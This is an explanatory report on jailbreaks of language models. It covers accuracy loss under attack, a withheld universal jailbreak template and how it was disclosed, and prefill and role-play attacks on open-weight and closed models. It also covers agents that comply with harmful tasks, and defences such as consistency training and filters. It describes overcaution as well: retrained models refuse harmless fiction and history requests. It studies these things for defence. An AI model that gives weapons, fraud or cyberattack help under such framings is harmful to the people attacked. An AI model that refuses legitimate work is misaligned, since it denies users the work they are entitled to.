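If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the tax measures quality separately from the success rate.

The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, varied widely among the eight attacks. Many-shot prompting reduced accuracy only slightly, while an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt reduced it by up to 92%. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. Larger models did not lose less accuracy in a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

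*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the difference came from weaker models failing to decode them. With jailbreaks based on role play or injected instructions, every model above Haiku lost less than 10% of its accuracy.

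The two studies used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. But in a preliminary test on a longer agent task, the average loss was 40%, so multiple-choice questions may understate the loss on complicated work.

Neither study tested a recent open-weight reasoning model. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, the role-play prompts seem to have made the small Llama model's answers much less useful. In one test, it gave few useful answers even to harmless requests. The same prompts might not affect a larger model as much.

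### A universal template, from discovery to disclosure

A *universal jailbreak* works across many harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic remark. On 9 September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who was working on ways to monitor AI agents at the MATS research programme, suspected that a prompt written to generate test data could be misused. Turning the prompt into a template that worked reliably on one model took two or three hours. The template could take any harmful request, and within about three days it had worked on three of four leading models without adjustment.

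Barton-Cooper published the results in 2026 but withheld the prompt. The tests used ClearHarm's 179 requests on 23 models from seven companies, each request both plainly worded and inside the template. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers by StrongREJECT's instructions, and only a perfect score of 1 counted as a success. These are the success rates with the template for some of the models:

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | High reasoning |
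|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |

All the models except Gemini are open-weight. Reasoning helped both Kimi models a great deal, had almost no effect on DeepSeek's and made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly worse. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. In the 42 cases where Kimi K2.5 still complied, its reasoning was about two and a half times as long and sometimes included the claim that the information was already public, much like the self-jailbreaking Yong and Bach described.

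The zeros come from a single run. No successes in 179 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, and a user may be able to try repeatedly. The strict threshold excludes partly harmful answers, so it probably understates how often the models gave some help. About 1% of the recorded successes were doubtful on inspection, such as refusals that leaked some information. A biologist who reviewed some of the Gemini and Grok answers found extensive detail that someone could act on, but also instructions that were incomplete or scientifically wrong, so a perfect score from the judge didn't guarantee a correct answer.

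Barton-Cooper also removed six parts of the template one at a time. Removing one part cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points but left it at 47% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing another made no difference on any model. The published account labels the parts only by number, says that all the techniques were already public, and removes the dangerous specifics from its sample answers. Readers can check the requests, the judge and the reasoning settings, but they can't rerun the attack or learn which technique a defence should target. AI safety institutes and affected developers can ask for the full version.

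Reaching those developers was difficult. Barton-Cooper started reporting the template in September 2025, through official channels where they existed and personal contacts where they didn't. An October report to xAI's safety address included evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon but received only an automated reply. Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable.

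*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes obstacles to reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that can stop them from discussing a flaw even after it is fixed. It is also unclear whether those agreements allow a researcher to warn another company whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Anthropic's separate channel for cyberattack jailbreaks requires no such agreement and lets researchers inform other companies.

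They propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, warn every affected developer at once and let researchers publish after a limited delay. Computer security has had a body like this since 1988. Both authors have an interest in easier reporting, since one found the template and the other runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally. But their claim that reporting channels are missing is easy to verify.

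### Whether to publish the prompt

Publishing a jailbreak prompt has scientific value because nobody can check a success rate without the prompt that produced it. Such checks matter because the judge and the number of attempts can change the result so much. Publication can also put pressure on a company that has ignored a private report, and it gives other developers an example to train against. But anyone can reuse a published template without any skill. Even if the prompt is withheld, attackers can use a table of success rates to choose which models to try.

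For a hosted model, delaying publication of a prompt can satisfy both sides, because the company gets a few months to fix the flaw and the prompt no longer works when it appears. With open weights, a prompt published after the delay still works on copies that people have already downloaded. Publication doesn't reliably lead to a fix in the next version either. The test-mode prompt that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been on social media since the previous model.

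People who hold the weights don't need a template, so the risk falls mainly on products whose users have only a chat box, such as the homework helper. Its operator could block the template with a filter or switch to a newer model, but only after learning that the template exists. The full account of the MATS template is available to developers and safety institutes, and the company running the homework helper is neither. A clearing house would need to warn the businesses that run open-weight models as well as the developers that made them, but nobody has a complete list of those businesses.

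Publishing the test design and results but withholding the prompt seems right for a template that works on weapons requests across many models. Withholding the prompt would be harder to justify for a jailbreak that only gets a chatbot to swear, because the exact wording would help other researchers more than it would help an attacker.

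## How well open-weight reasoning models resist

Open-weight reasoning models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, and even a single model's results can vary greatly from test to test. The main independent tests since 2025 differ so much in design that a lower attack success rate in a later test doesn't by itself mean that models have improved.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

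Both gpt-oss and DeepSeek have open weights, so this does not compare open models with closed ones. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, one of them could have responded to 32% of the requests and the others to none.

NIST's announcement doesn't name the jailbreak or give the number of requests. It also doesn't say how often R1-0528 complied without the jailbreak, so readers can't tell how much of the 94% the jailbreak added. The announcement has a political purpose too, and quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But a gap of 86 percentage points is probably too large for presentation to explain. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, so the result doesn't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

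Later tests also found that DeepSeek's models resisted poorly. Cisco's staged conversations succeeded about 80% of the time on V3.1, and in May 2026 FAR.AI's test-mode prompt succeeded every time on V4-Pro.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, including sabotage and evading common defences. Many cyber tasks are as useful to defenders as to attackers, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model it tested.

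GLM-5.2 ran at its maximum reasoning setting with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which seems to be how Z.ai serves it to users. To check that the rounding hardly reduced the model's performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics tests.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks tends to exaggerate how well attacks work. If each jailbreak had a 10% chance of success on each of 30 requests, and all the results were independent, the best jailbreak would score about 22% on average through luck. In a separate test of agent hijacking, CAISI avoided this problem by choosing the attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring them on another. It doesn't mention doing so for the jailbreaks. But the error would make GLM-5.2 look weaker than it is, so it can't explain the low success rate.

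To measure detail, CAISI also counted how many of the keywords relevant to a request appeared in each response. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses to cyber requests less detailed, and jailbreaks often did the same in biology. This resembles the jailbreak tax, although keyword counts don't measure accuracy. GLM-5.2 did less well on the biology requests overall. It answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models.

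In another test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on 10 tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It had up to 300 messages for each task and never refused. Each task supplied a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model had to build the most powerful exploit it could. The tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and a security team might make the same request.

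These weren't jailbreaks, because there was no refusal to bypass, so a jailbreak test would miss the problem. An attacker who can describe a task in neutral terms doesn't need a persona or a secret phrase. NIST reports that a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found the same weakness in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was also more capable than GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

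CAISI's two evaluations can't show whether open-weight models improved between September 2025 and July 2026, because they tested different models with different attacks. Results from the MATS template are better evidence, since Barton-Cooper used the same prompt and requests throughout. Kimi K3 resisted the template far better than Kimi K2.5 had, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as vulnerable as V3.2.

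### Kimi K3.1 Pro, October and November 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

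These figures measure how well the model performs when it attempts a task, not how often it refuses. The cuts reduced the rise by 9.5 percentage points, from 57.2 to 47.7. The released model is still far better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor, so a failure to refuse could do more harm.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in FAR.AI's tests, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly. When the researchers prefilled the opening of its answer with a short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, which is the highest rate they found, not an average. They used the same text every time, and it worked in all the areas they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

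Prefilling requires more access than a chat box provides, so pupils using a homework helper built on Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't use this attack. The programmer who built the helper could, if the hosting service accepts prefill.

The result means that people who run their own copy can get past the model's refusals without altering it. Abliteration takes some work and can affect other abilities, whereas a prefill is a few words of text that anyone can reuse. The result also fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety alignment, in which a model refuses mainly by beginning its answer with a refusal. If that happened here, the 0.3% shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro reliably begins that way, but it is little evidence of what the model does once an answer has begun differently.

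For a company running a chatbot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure against the test-mode prompt is much worse, because that prompt needed only the user's message.

### Agents given harmful tasks, December 2026

Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. It covers 15 open-weight models. Arena chose 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations between users and AI models, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each model attempted every request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped.

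On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%.

Repeating a request helped, but less than it would have if every request were equally likely to succeed. If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying with every request, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, but the actual figure was 68.3%. The model must therefore have complied readily with some requests and rarely or never with others. Across all 15 models, the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose from about 15% with one attempt to 28.8% with five.

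Kimi K3.1 Pro's 8.4% is far above the 0.3% that FAR.AI found with direct requests, but the figures are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI asked for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which developers train models hardest to refuse, while Arena's requests included frauds and privacy violations that real users had asked for. The models in Arena's test complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests. They also had tools, and a model that has learned to refuse in words may not refuse when its first step is a tool call.

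Arena found some support for that last explanation. Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool and 2.1% of the time when they began by writing text. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. Starting with text may not itself make a model safer, because a model that is about to refuse has no reason to use a tool first. To find out, someone would have to make the same models write a sentence before acting and see whether compliance fell.

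Arena describes the ranking as a preview. The test measures how often the models help when given a harmful task, but no human pressed them further after they refused, so it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a determined attacker. Arena plans to test closed models with the same method.

### When every model passes

Some published results suggest that open-weight models need little more work to resist jailbreaks. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude with three open-weight models: a Kimi model, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the four refused between 96% and 99% of HarmBench requests, and none of the stored prompts from two well-known automatic jailbreak methods worked on them. On Ubicloud's overall score for familiar tests like these, Kimi and Nemotron came within 1.4 points of Claude.

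This is probably because the tests are old. HarmBench has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against its requests, and a stored jailbreak can't adapt to a new model as a person would. Kimi K3.1 Pro would also look nearly perfect to anyone who tested it only with FAR.AI's direct requests. Ubicloud itself warns that a buyer who relied only on the familiar tests would wrongly conclude that the leading open-weight models are about as safe as the closed one.

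### Comparing open and closed models

A closed model usually comes with filters outside the model, which can block a request before the model sees it or an answer before the user does. For a filter that checks answers,

share of harmful answers delivered = share the model writes × share the filter misses

Suppose two models have the same refusal training, and under a jailbreak each writes a harmful answer 40% of the time. If one runs behind a filter that misses a tenth of these answers, its users receive harmful answers to 4% of requests. The other, tested from downloaded weights with no filter, gives harmful answers to 40% of requests, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from the filter.

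Several of the main comparisons, including CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models, test closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index covering 56 models, does this by running the open-weight models locally, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. This approach is sensible for finding out which model is easiest to misuse, but misleading for judging which developer has the better refusal training, or for a company planning to put its own filter in front of an open-weight model.

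Isolating the effect of refusal training in closed models requires testing them with their filters off. CAISI had access to versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters but with refusal training intact. It used them only to measure capabilities, because it wanted the safeguard tests to reflect what the public gets. Running the same 30 cyber requests and 30 jailbreaks on those versions would have shown how much of the protection came from the models themselves.

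The opposite approach is to test an open-weight model with and without a filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, with the same model's official weights on another company's servers without a filter. But reasoning was on only in the first set-up. Reasoning made Kimi K3 much more resistant to the MATS template, so a difference between Agarwal's two set-ups could come from either the reasoning or the filter.

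Closed models also differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four of them with a toolkit that automatically breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them. It estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one limited to cyberattacks cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

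*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical paper, separately estimates the cost of finding a single universal jailbreak, because an attacker needs only one. Dividing the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found can understate that cost. If $3,000 produced 100 jailbreaks, the average would be $30 each. But if all 100 were slight variations on one idea, finding the first might cost much more than $30, because the attacker would have to come across that idea before any of them worked. The figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

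The judge may also have made Gemini look safer than it is. When people checked the judge's verdicts, they found it had missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 24.7% (95% interval 16.8% to 34.8%). The check included no harmful answers from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it gives no miss rate for those models.

The safety company Gray Swan reports a smaller but still important spread among newer closed models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 25% of the time on the first model and 69% on the second.

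Whether a model's weights are open is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. The closed Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more vulnerable to the MATS template than the open-weight GLM-5.2. The best-protected services in these tests are closed, but some other closed services were jailbroken for the price of a restaurant meal.

Success rates don't capture one advantage that closed developers have. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that they can see who is using a model and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. Someone who tries 20 jailbreaks on a closed service risks losing the account after the third, but could try all 20 on a downloaded model without anyone seeing the failures.

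## Defences and who can apply them

Before releasing a model, a developer can change how it refuses requests. A company that hosts the model can filter messages, limit what users control and retrain its own copy. When people run the weights themselves, nobody else can make them keep a safeguard.

### Consistency training

A model that refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a story has already given a good response to one version. Consistency training teaches it to give that response to both. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two forms. The one that works on the model's outputs has three steps:

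1. Wrap a plain harmful request in a jailbreak, such as role play.
2. Run the model on both versions, and keep the pair only if the model refuses the plain request and answers the wrapped one.
3. Fine-tune the model to respond to the wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one.

Nobody has to write the refusals by hand, and a developer who changes the safety policy can generate new ones. But the method only extends refusals that the model already has. Without the filter in the second step, it could train a model to be consistently unsafe.

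The other form reduces the squared distance between the model's activations for the wrapped request and the original model's activations for the plain one, over the closing tokens that the two prompts share. If these activations are (4, 6) and (1, 2), for example, the squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25, and training pushes it towards zero.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, with reasoning off. Each figure is an average over two test sets, and the harmless requests looked harmful.

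| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On ClearHarm alone, training on outputs cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. Training on activations hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests, so the output method probably lowered helpfulness on these difficult prompts by about 13 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the harmless sets contained only 191 prompts. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the loss, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own.

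The jailbreaks were fixed prompts, some of kinds included in the training, and no attacker adapted them to the retrained model. The same training also helped four open-weight Gemma models, but a later attempt to train one of them, Gemma-3-27B, failed. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded on it 49% of the time before output training and 51% after. They trained only a small set of added weights, not the model's own, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier result.

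Gautam and colleagues had much better results against prefill. After they trained Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse despite a compliant opening, prefilling no longer raised the rate of harmful answers. Before training, it had raised Gemma's rate by 52 percentage points. Matching activations did not help against prefill because the text before the prefill is the same in both versions, so there is no difference for the training to remove.

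Training can give a model only a narrow defence. Gautam and colleagues also studied prompts that list harmless biographical facts until the model takes on the identity of the person they describe. Output training on facts about Hitler stopped this for 43 other characters, but none of their methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it. Training against one problem can also make another worse. When they trained Gemma to stay calm while a user kept rejecting its answers, the success rate of jailbreaks against it rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because it had learned to keep engaging when it should have refused.

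### Learning from the model's own answers

The output method shows a model finished refusals but never corrects the answers it would have written itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use two copies of the model to do that. The copy in training, the student, receives the wrapped request and writes an answer. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. For token yₜ, the training signal is

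δₜ = log P(yₜ | wrapped request, earlier tokens) − log P(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

where the first probability is the student's and the second is the teacher's. Suppose the student opens with a compliant word to which it gave a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.003. The signal is log 200, or about 5.3, and training makes that word much less likely. If the student opens with a word of refusal at 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the signal is about −1.1, and the word becomes more likely. The student then writes new answers, so the corrections keep up with its current behaviour.

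Han and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests wrapped in role play or invented scenarios. Before training, fixed jailbreaks of the same kind succeeded on 32% to 38% of new requests. After training, they succeeded on at most 4.1% with the older output method and 1.1% with the newer one, a difference too small to favour either method.

A stronger test did show a difference between the methods. For each retrained model, the team trained another language model to attack it, with a reward for every harmful answer. The attacker revised its prompts in response to refusals and had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how the retrained models scored on three ability tests. Han and colleagues' summary figures for the older method are inconsistent, so the table uses their detailed results.

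| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Science | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, older method | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, new method | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, older method | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, new method | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
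| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, older method | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, new method | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The older method's 0% on gpt-oss-20b is worthless as a defence because the model had largely stopped giving usable answers to anything. It scored 3.5% on the science test, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The new method preserved most of gpt-oss-20b's ability, but Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, which is too large a loss to call minimal. As with the DirectRefusal training described earlier, practice on short refusals may have taught the model to reason less. None of the three tests consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the table provides little evidence about over-refusal.

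This is the most relevant result here for role framing, because two of the models are reasoning models and the attacker could adapt. It may not extend to prefill. The teacher scores each token given the ones before it, and a model with shallow safety alignment tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. The teacher would then score most of the later tokens favourably, and nearly all the correction would apply to the opening.

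The three training runs took about 16 hours in total, so a company that hosts a small open-weight model could do this itself.

### Repairing one known weakness

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer when the user asks how people did it in the past. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tried to repair that weakness without changing much else. They traced which parts of a model influenced its answer when the past-tense wording worked and when it failed, and found a few attention heads that mattered only when it worked. Switching off those heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the attack's success rate only from 42% to 29%.

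They therefore adjusted the heads more finely, by learning a multiplier for each number that a head outputs. For example, if a head outputs (2, −1, 4) and the multipliers are (0.5, 1, 0.1), the rest of the model receives (1, −1, 0.4). They kept the multipliers fixed while they fine-tuned the whole model to refuse, then removed them. The model couldn't rely on the weak heads during fine-tuning, so it had to learn another way to refuse.

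| Model | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Difficult harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2% → 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2% → 72.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5% → 60.6% |

Refusals of harmless requests rose sharply while knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only knowledge would miss the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning could be even worse. One version eliminated the attack on Qwen2.5-7B but made the model refuse 98.5% of the difficult harmless requests.

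Park and colleagues also tested the repaired Llama model against two kinds of attack that don't use role play. One attack's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and the other's from 30% to 15%. They take this as a sign that the repair generalises, but a model that refuses two-thirds of difficult harmless requests would probably resist many attacks just by refusing more. The main test also drew on the same 100 requests as the repair, and no attacker learned from the repaired model's refusals.

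### Building several routes to refusal

Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training targets a more general weakness, which is that refusal relies on one direction in the model's activations. In each of ten cycles, the researchers find the direction that currently controls refusal, block it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests without them. They also train it to keep its original behaviour on 4,700 harmless requests, with nothing blocked.

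The tests covered five models and six kinds of attack, three of which searched for prompts that worked on the retrained model itself. Retraining reduced the average attack success rate to 1.6%, from between 10.9% and 47.5% depending on the model. One of the adaptive attacks uses a second language model to write and revise fictional scenarios, much like role framing. Its success rate fell from between 11% and 32% to at most 4%. An attacker who tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request still succeeded 14% of the time on Llama2-7B, down from 98% before retraining.

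The reported 88.5% rate of compliance with harmless requests averages ordinary requests with ones that only sound harmful. On requests that only sound harmful, compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6% on average. The change varied widely between models. Llama2-7B fell from 72% to 46%, while Qwen2.5-14B rose from 94% to 96%. The test used only 50 such requests, and the training had included 200 others from the same collection, so compliance may fall further on unfamiliar ones.

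The training was much less effective against prefilling. Llama3-8B had the best result against ordinary jailbreaks, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%, but prefilling still got harmful answers from it at least 83.5% of the time. A developer who wants protection against both would probably have to train on prefills as well, as Gautam and colleagues did. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models and warn that refusal may work differently in them, so the method might not transfer directly. Deliberative alignment is the better-tested approach for reasoning models.

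### What a host can add

Like the developers of closed models, a host can filter the user's messages with an *input classifier* and the model's answers with an *output classifier*. An input classifier can block a request before the model generates a bad answer, but it has to detect a harmful request inside whatever story surrounds it. It can also learn to flag the story itself, as Bosco and Srinivasan's classifier did at first. An output classifier is harder to get past with a false identity or a code word, because instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever the user claimed to be. Its main drawbacks are extra computing and delay, since the host has to hold back at least part of the answer while the classifier checks it.

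Even an accurate filter can block more honest users than attackers. In an invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. To block fewer harmless requests, the host might run a more careful check, which needs more compute, on only the 1,089 flagged requests. If that check confirmed 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, the service would block about 86 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones.

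There is little good evidence of how much protection such filters add to open-weight models. The comparison of Kimi K3 with and without a filter, described in the previous section, also changed the reasoning setting, so it does not isolate the filter's effect. Narrower checks, such as the payment check in the bank experiment and the role-spoofing detector, have clearer results. Both compare something with a trusted record, which is much easier than judging whether a piece of fiction reveals too much.

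A host can also monitor the reasoning trace. This should work well when a model recognises a request as harmful and complies anyway, as in most of the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach found. But a harmful answer can follow safe reasoning, so the monitor has to check the answer too. Training a model to produce safe-looking traces could make the monitor less useful.

The simplest measure is to restrict what users and customers can write. A host can refuse requests that include prefilled answers or reasoning, which would block the prefill attack that got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. Programmers would lose a convenient way to control an answer's format, though the host could still allow a few fixed openings, such as the bracket that starts a JSON file. The host can also put its own safety policy in the system message and stop customers from removing it. How much that helps depends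 on how reliably the model follows the system message.

Hosts that can edit activations can also use defences such as activation capping and the combined refusal and persona edit. These need careful adjustment for each model.

### When the user holds the weights

Someone who runs a private copy doesn't have to apply any of these measures, and can even remove the model's refusals altogether. Abliteration does this by editing the weights so that the refusal direction no longer has an effect. When Coalson and Hong blocked that direction at runtime in four ordinary chat models, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 92% of requests, with no jailbreak in the prompt. People also share models that have already been altered, so a user may not need to alter one themselves. Gautam and colleagues used an abliterated Gemma model to write the prefills for their experiment.

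Fail-closed training makes this kind of editing harder. With the same direction blocked, the retrained versions of the four models gave harmful answers at most 1.5% of the time. Coalson and Hong also tried switching off the neurons most closely tied to safety. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on harmless tasks. The retrained models lost about 19% before any of them passed 85%. Neither test covers someone who fine-tunes the model on examples of compliance, a standard way to change a model's behaviour.

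Resistance to prompts therefore gives only a lower bound on misuse, and it is more useful to ask what the model can do once it stops refusing. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits for government testers, but in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, its limited ability did more to prevent harm than its refusals did. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model gained full control of the targeted software in none of these tasks. The most capable comparison models, closed American models running with their external safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

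### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can try to limit a model's dangerous abilities by removing relevant material from its training data. OpenAI did this for some hazardous topics in gpt-oss, and Moonshot did it for cyberattacks in Kimi K3.1 Pro. A user can't prompt or edit a model into recalling something it never learned, so the protection remains when the weights are shared. A determined user could still train the model on the missing knowledge or supply it in the prompt.

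Moonshot's result shows that the effect can be limited. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on Moonshot's own exploit test, but its score fell only from 90.5% to 81%. Exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong reason to preserve.

But Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, by Moonshot's count. The released Kimi didn't beat that score, though the uncut version would have, so Moonshot achieved its aim on this measure.

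The measured effect of the cuts is open to doubt because Moonshot hasn't published the test. Outsiders can't check whether the tasks depend on the kind of material it removed, and they can't repeat the comparison with the uncut version. The test could understate the effect if it mostly covers well-known types of flaw, or overstate it if it closely matches the removed documents. It is also unclear whether the cuts weakened the model's other abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, which suggests that its general programming ability survived. But Moonshot would have to run the uncut version on the same test to show that the removal didn't lower the score.

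### The cost to fiction, teaching and security work

The main objection to stronger refusals is that they make models less useful to people with good reasons to ask about harmful things. This applies especially to consistency training, which treats the story around a request as irrelevant, though the story sometimes changes what the user wants. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts and tries to trick a potential victim. The model trained with the older method writes the scene, while the one trained with the new method refuses and suggests a more positive film. Han and colleagues count the refusal as a success, but a screenwriter wouldn't, because such scenes are common in crime dramas.

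Teachers could have a similar problem with a model trained to treat the past tense as a warning sign, since people normally use it to ask about history. Park and colleagues' harmless test requests cover many subjects, so their results don't show how much this training would disrupt history lessons. The study of students in a defence competition found that security staff already get more refusals when they mention that they have authorisation. Removing cyberattack material from the training data would affect them too, and no login or explanation could restore the missing knowledge.

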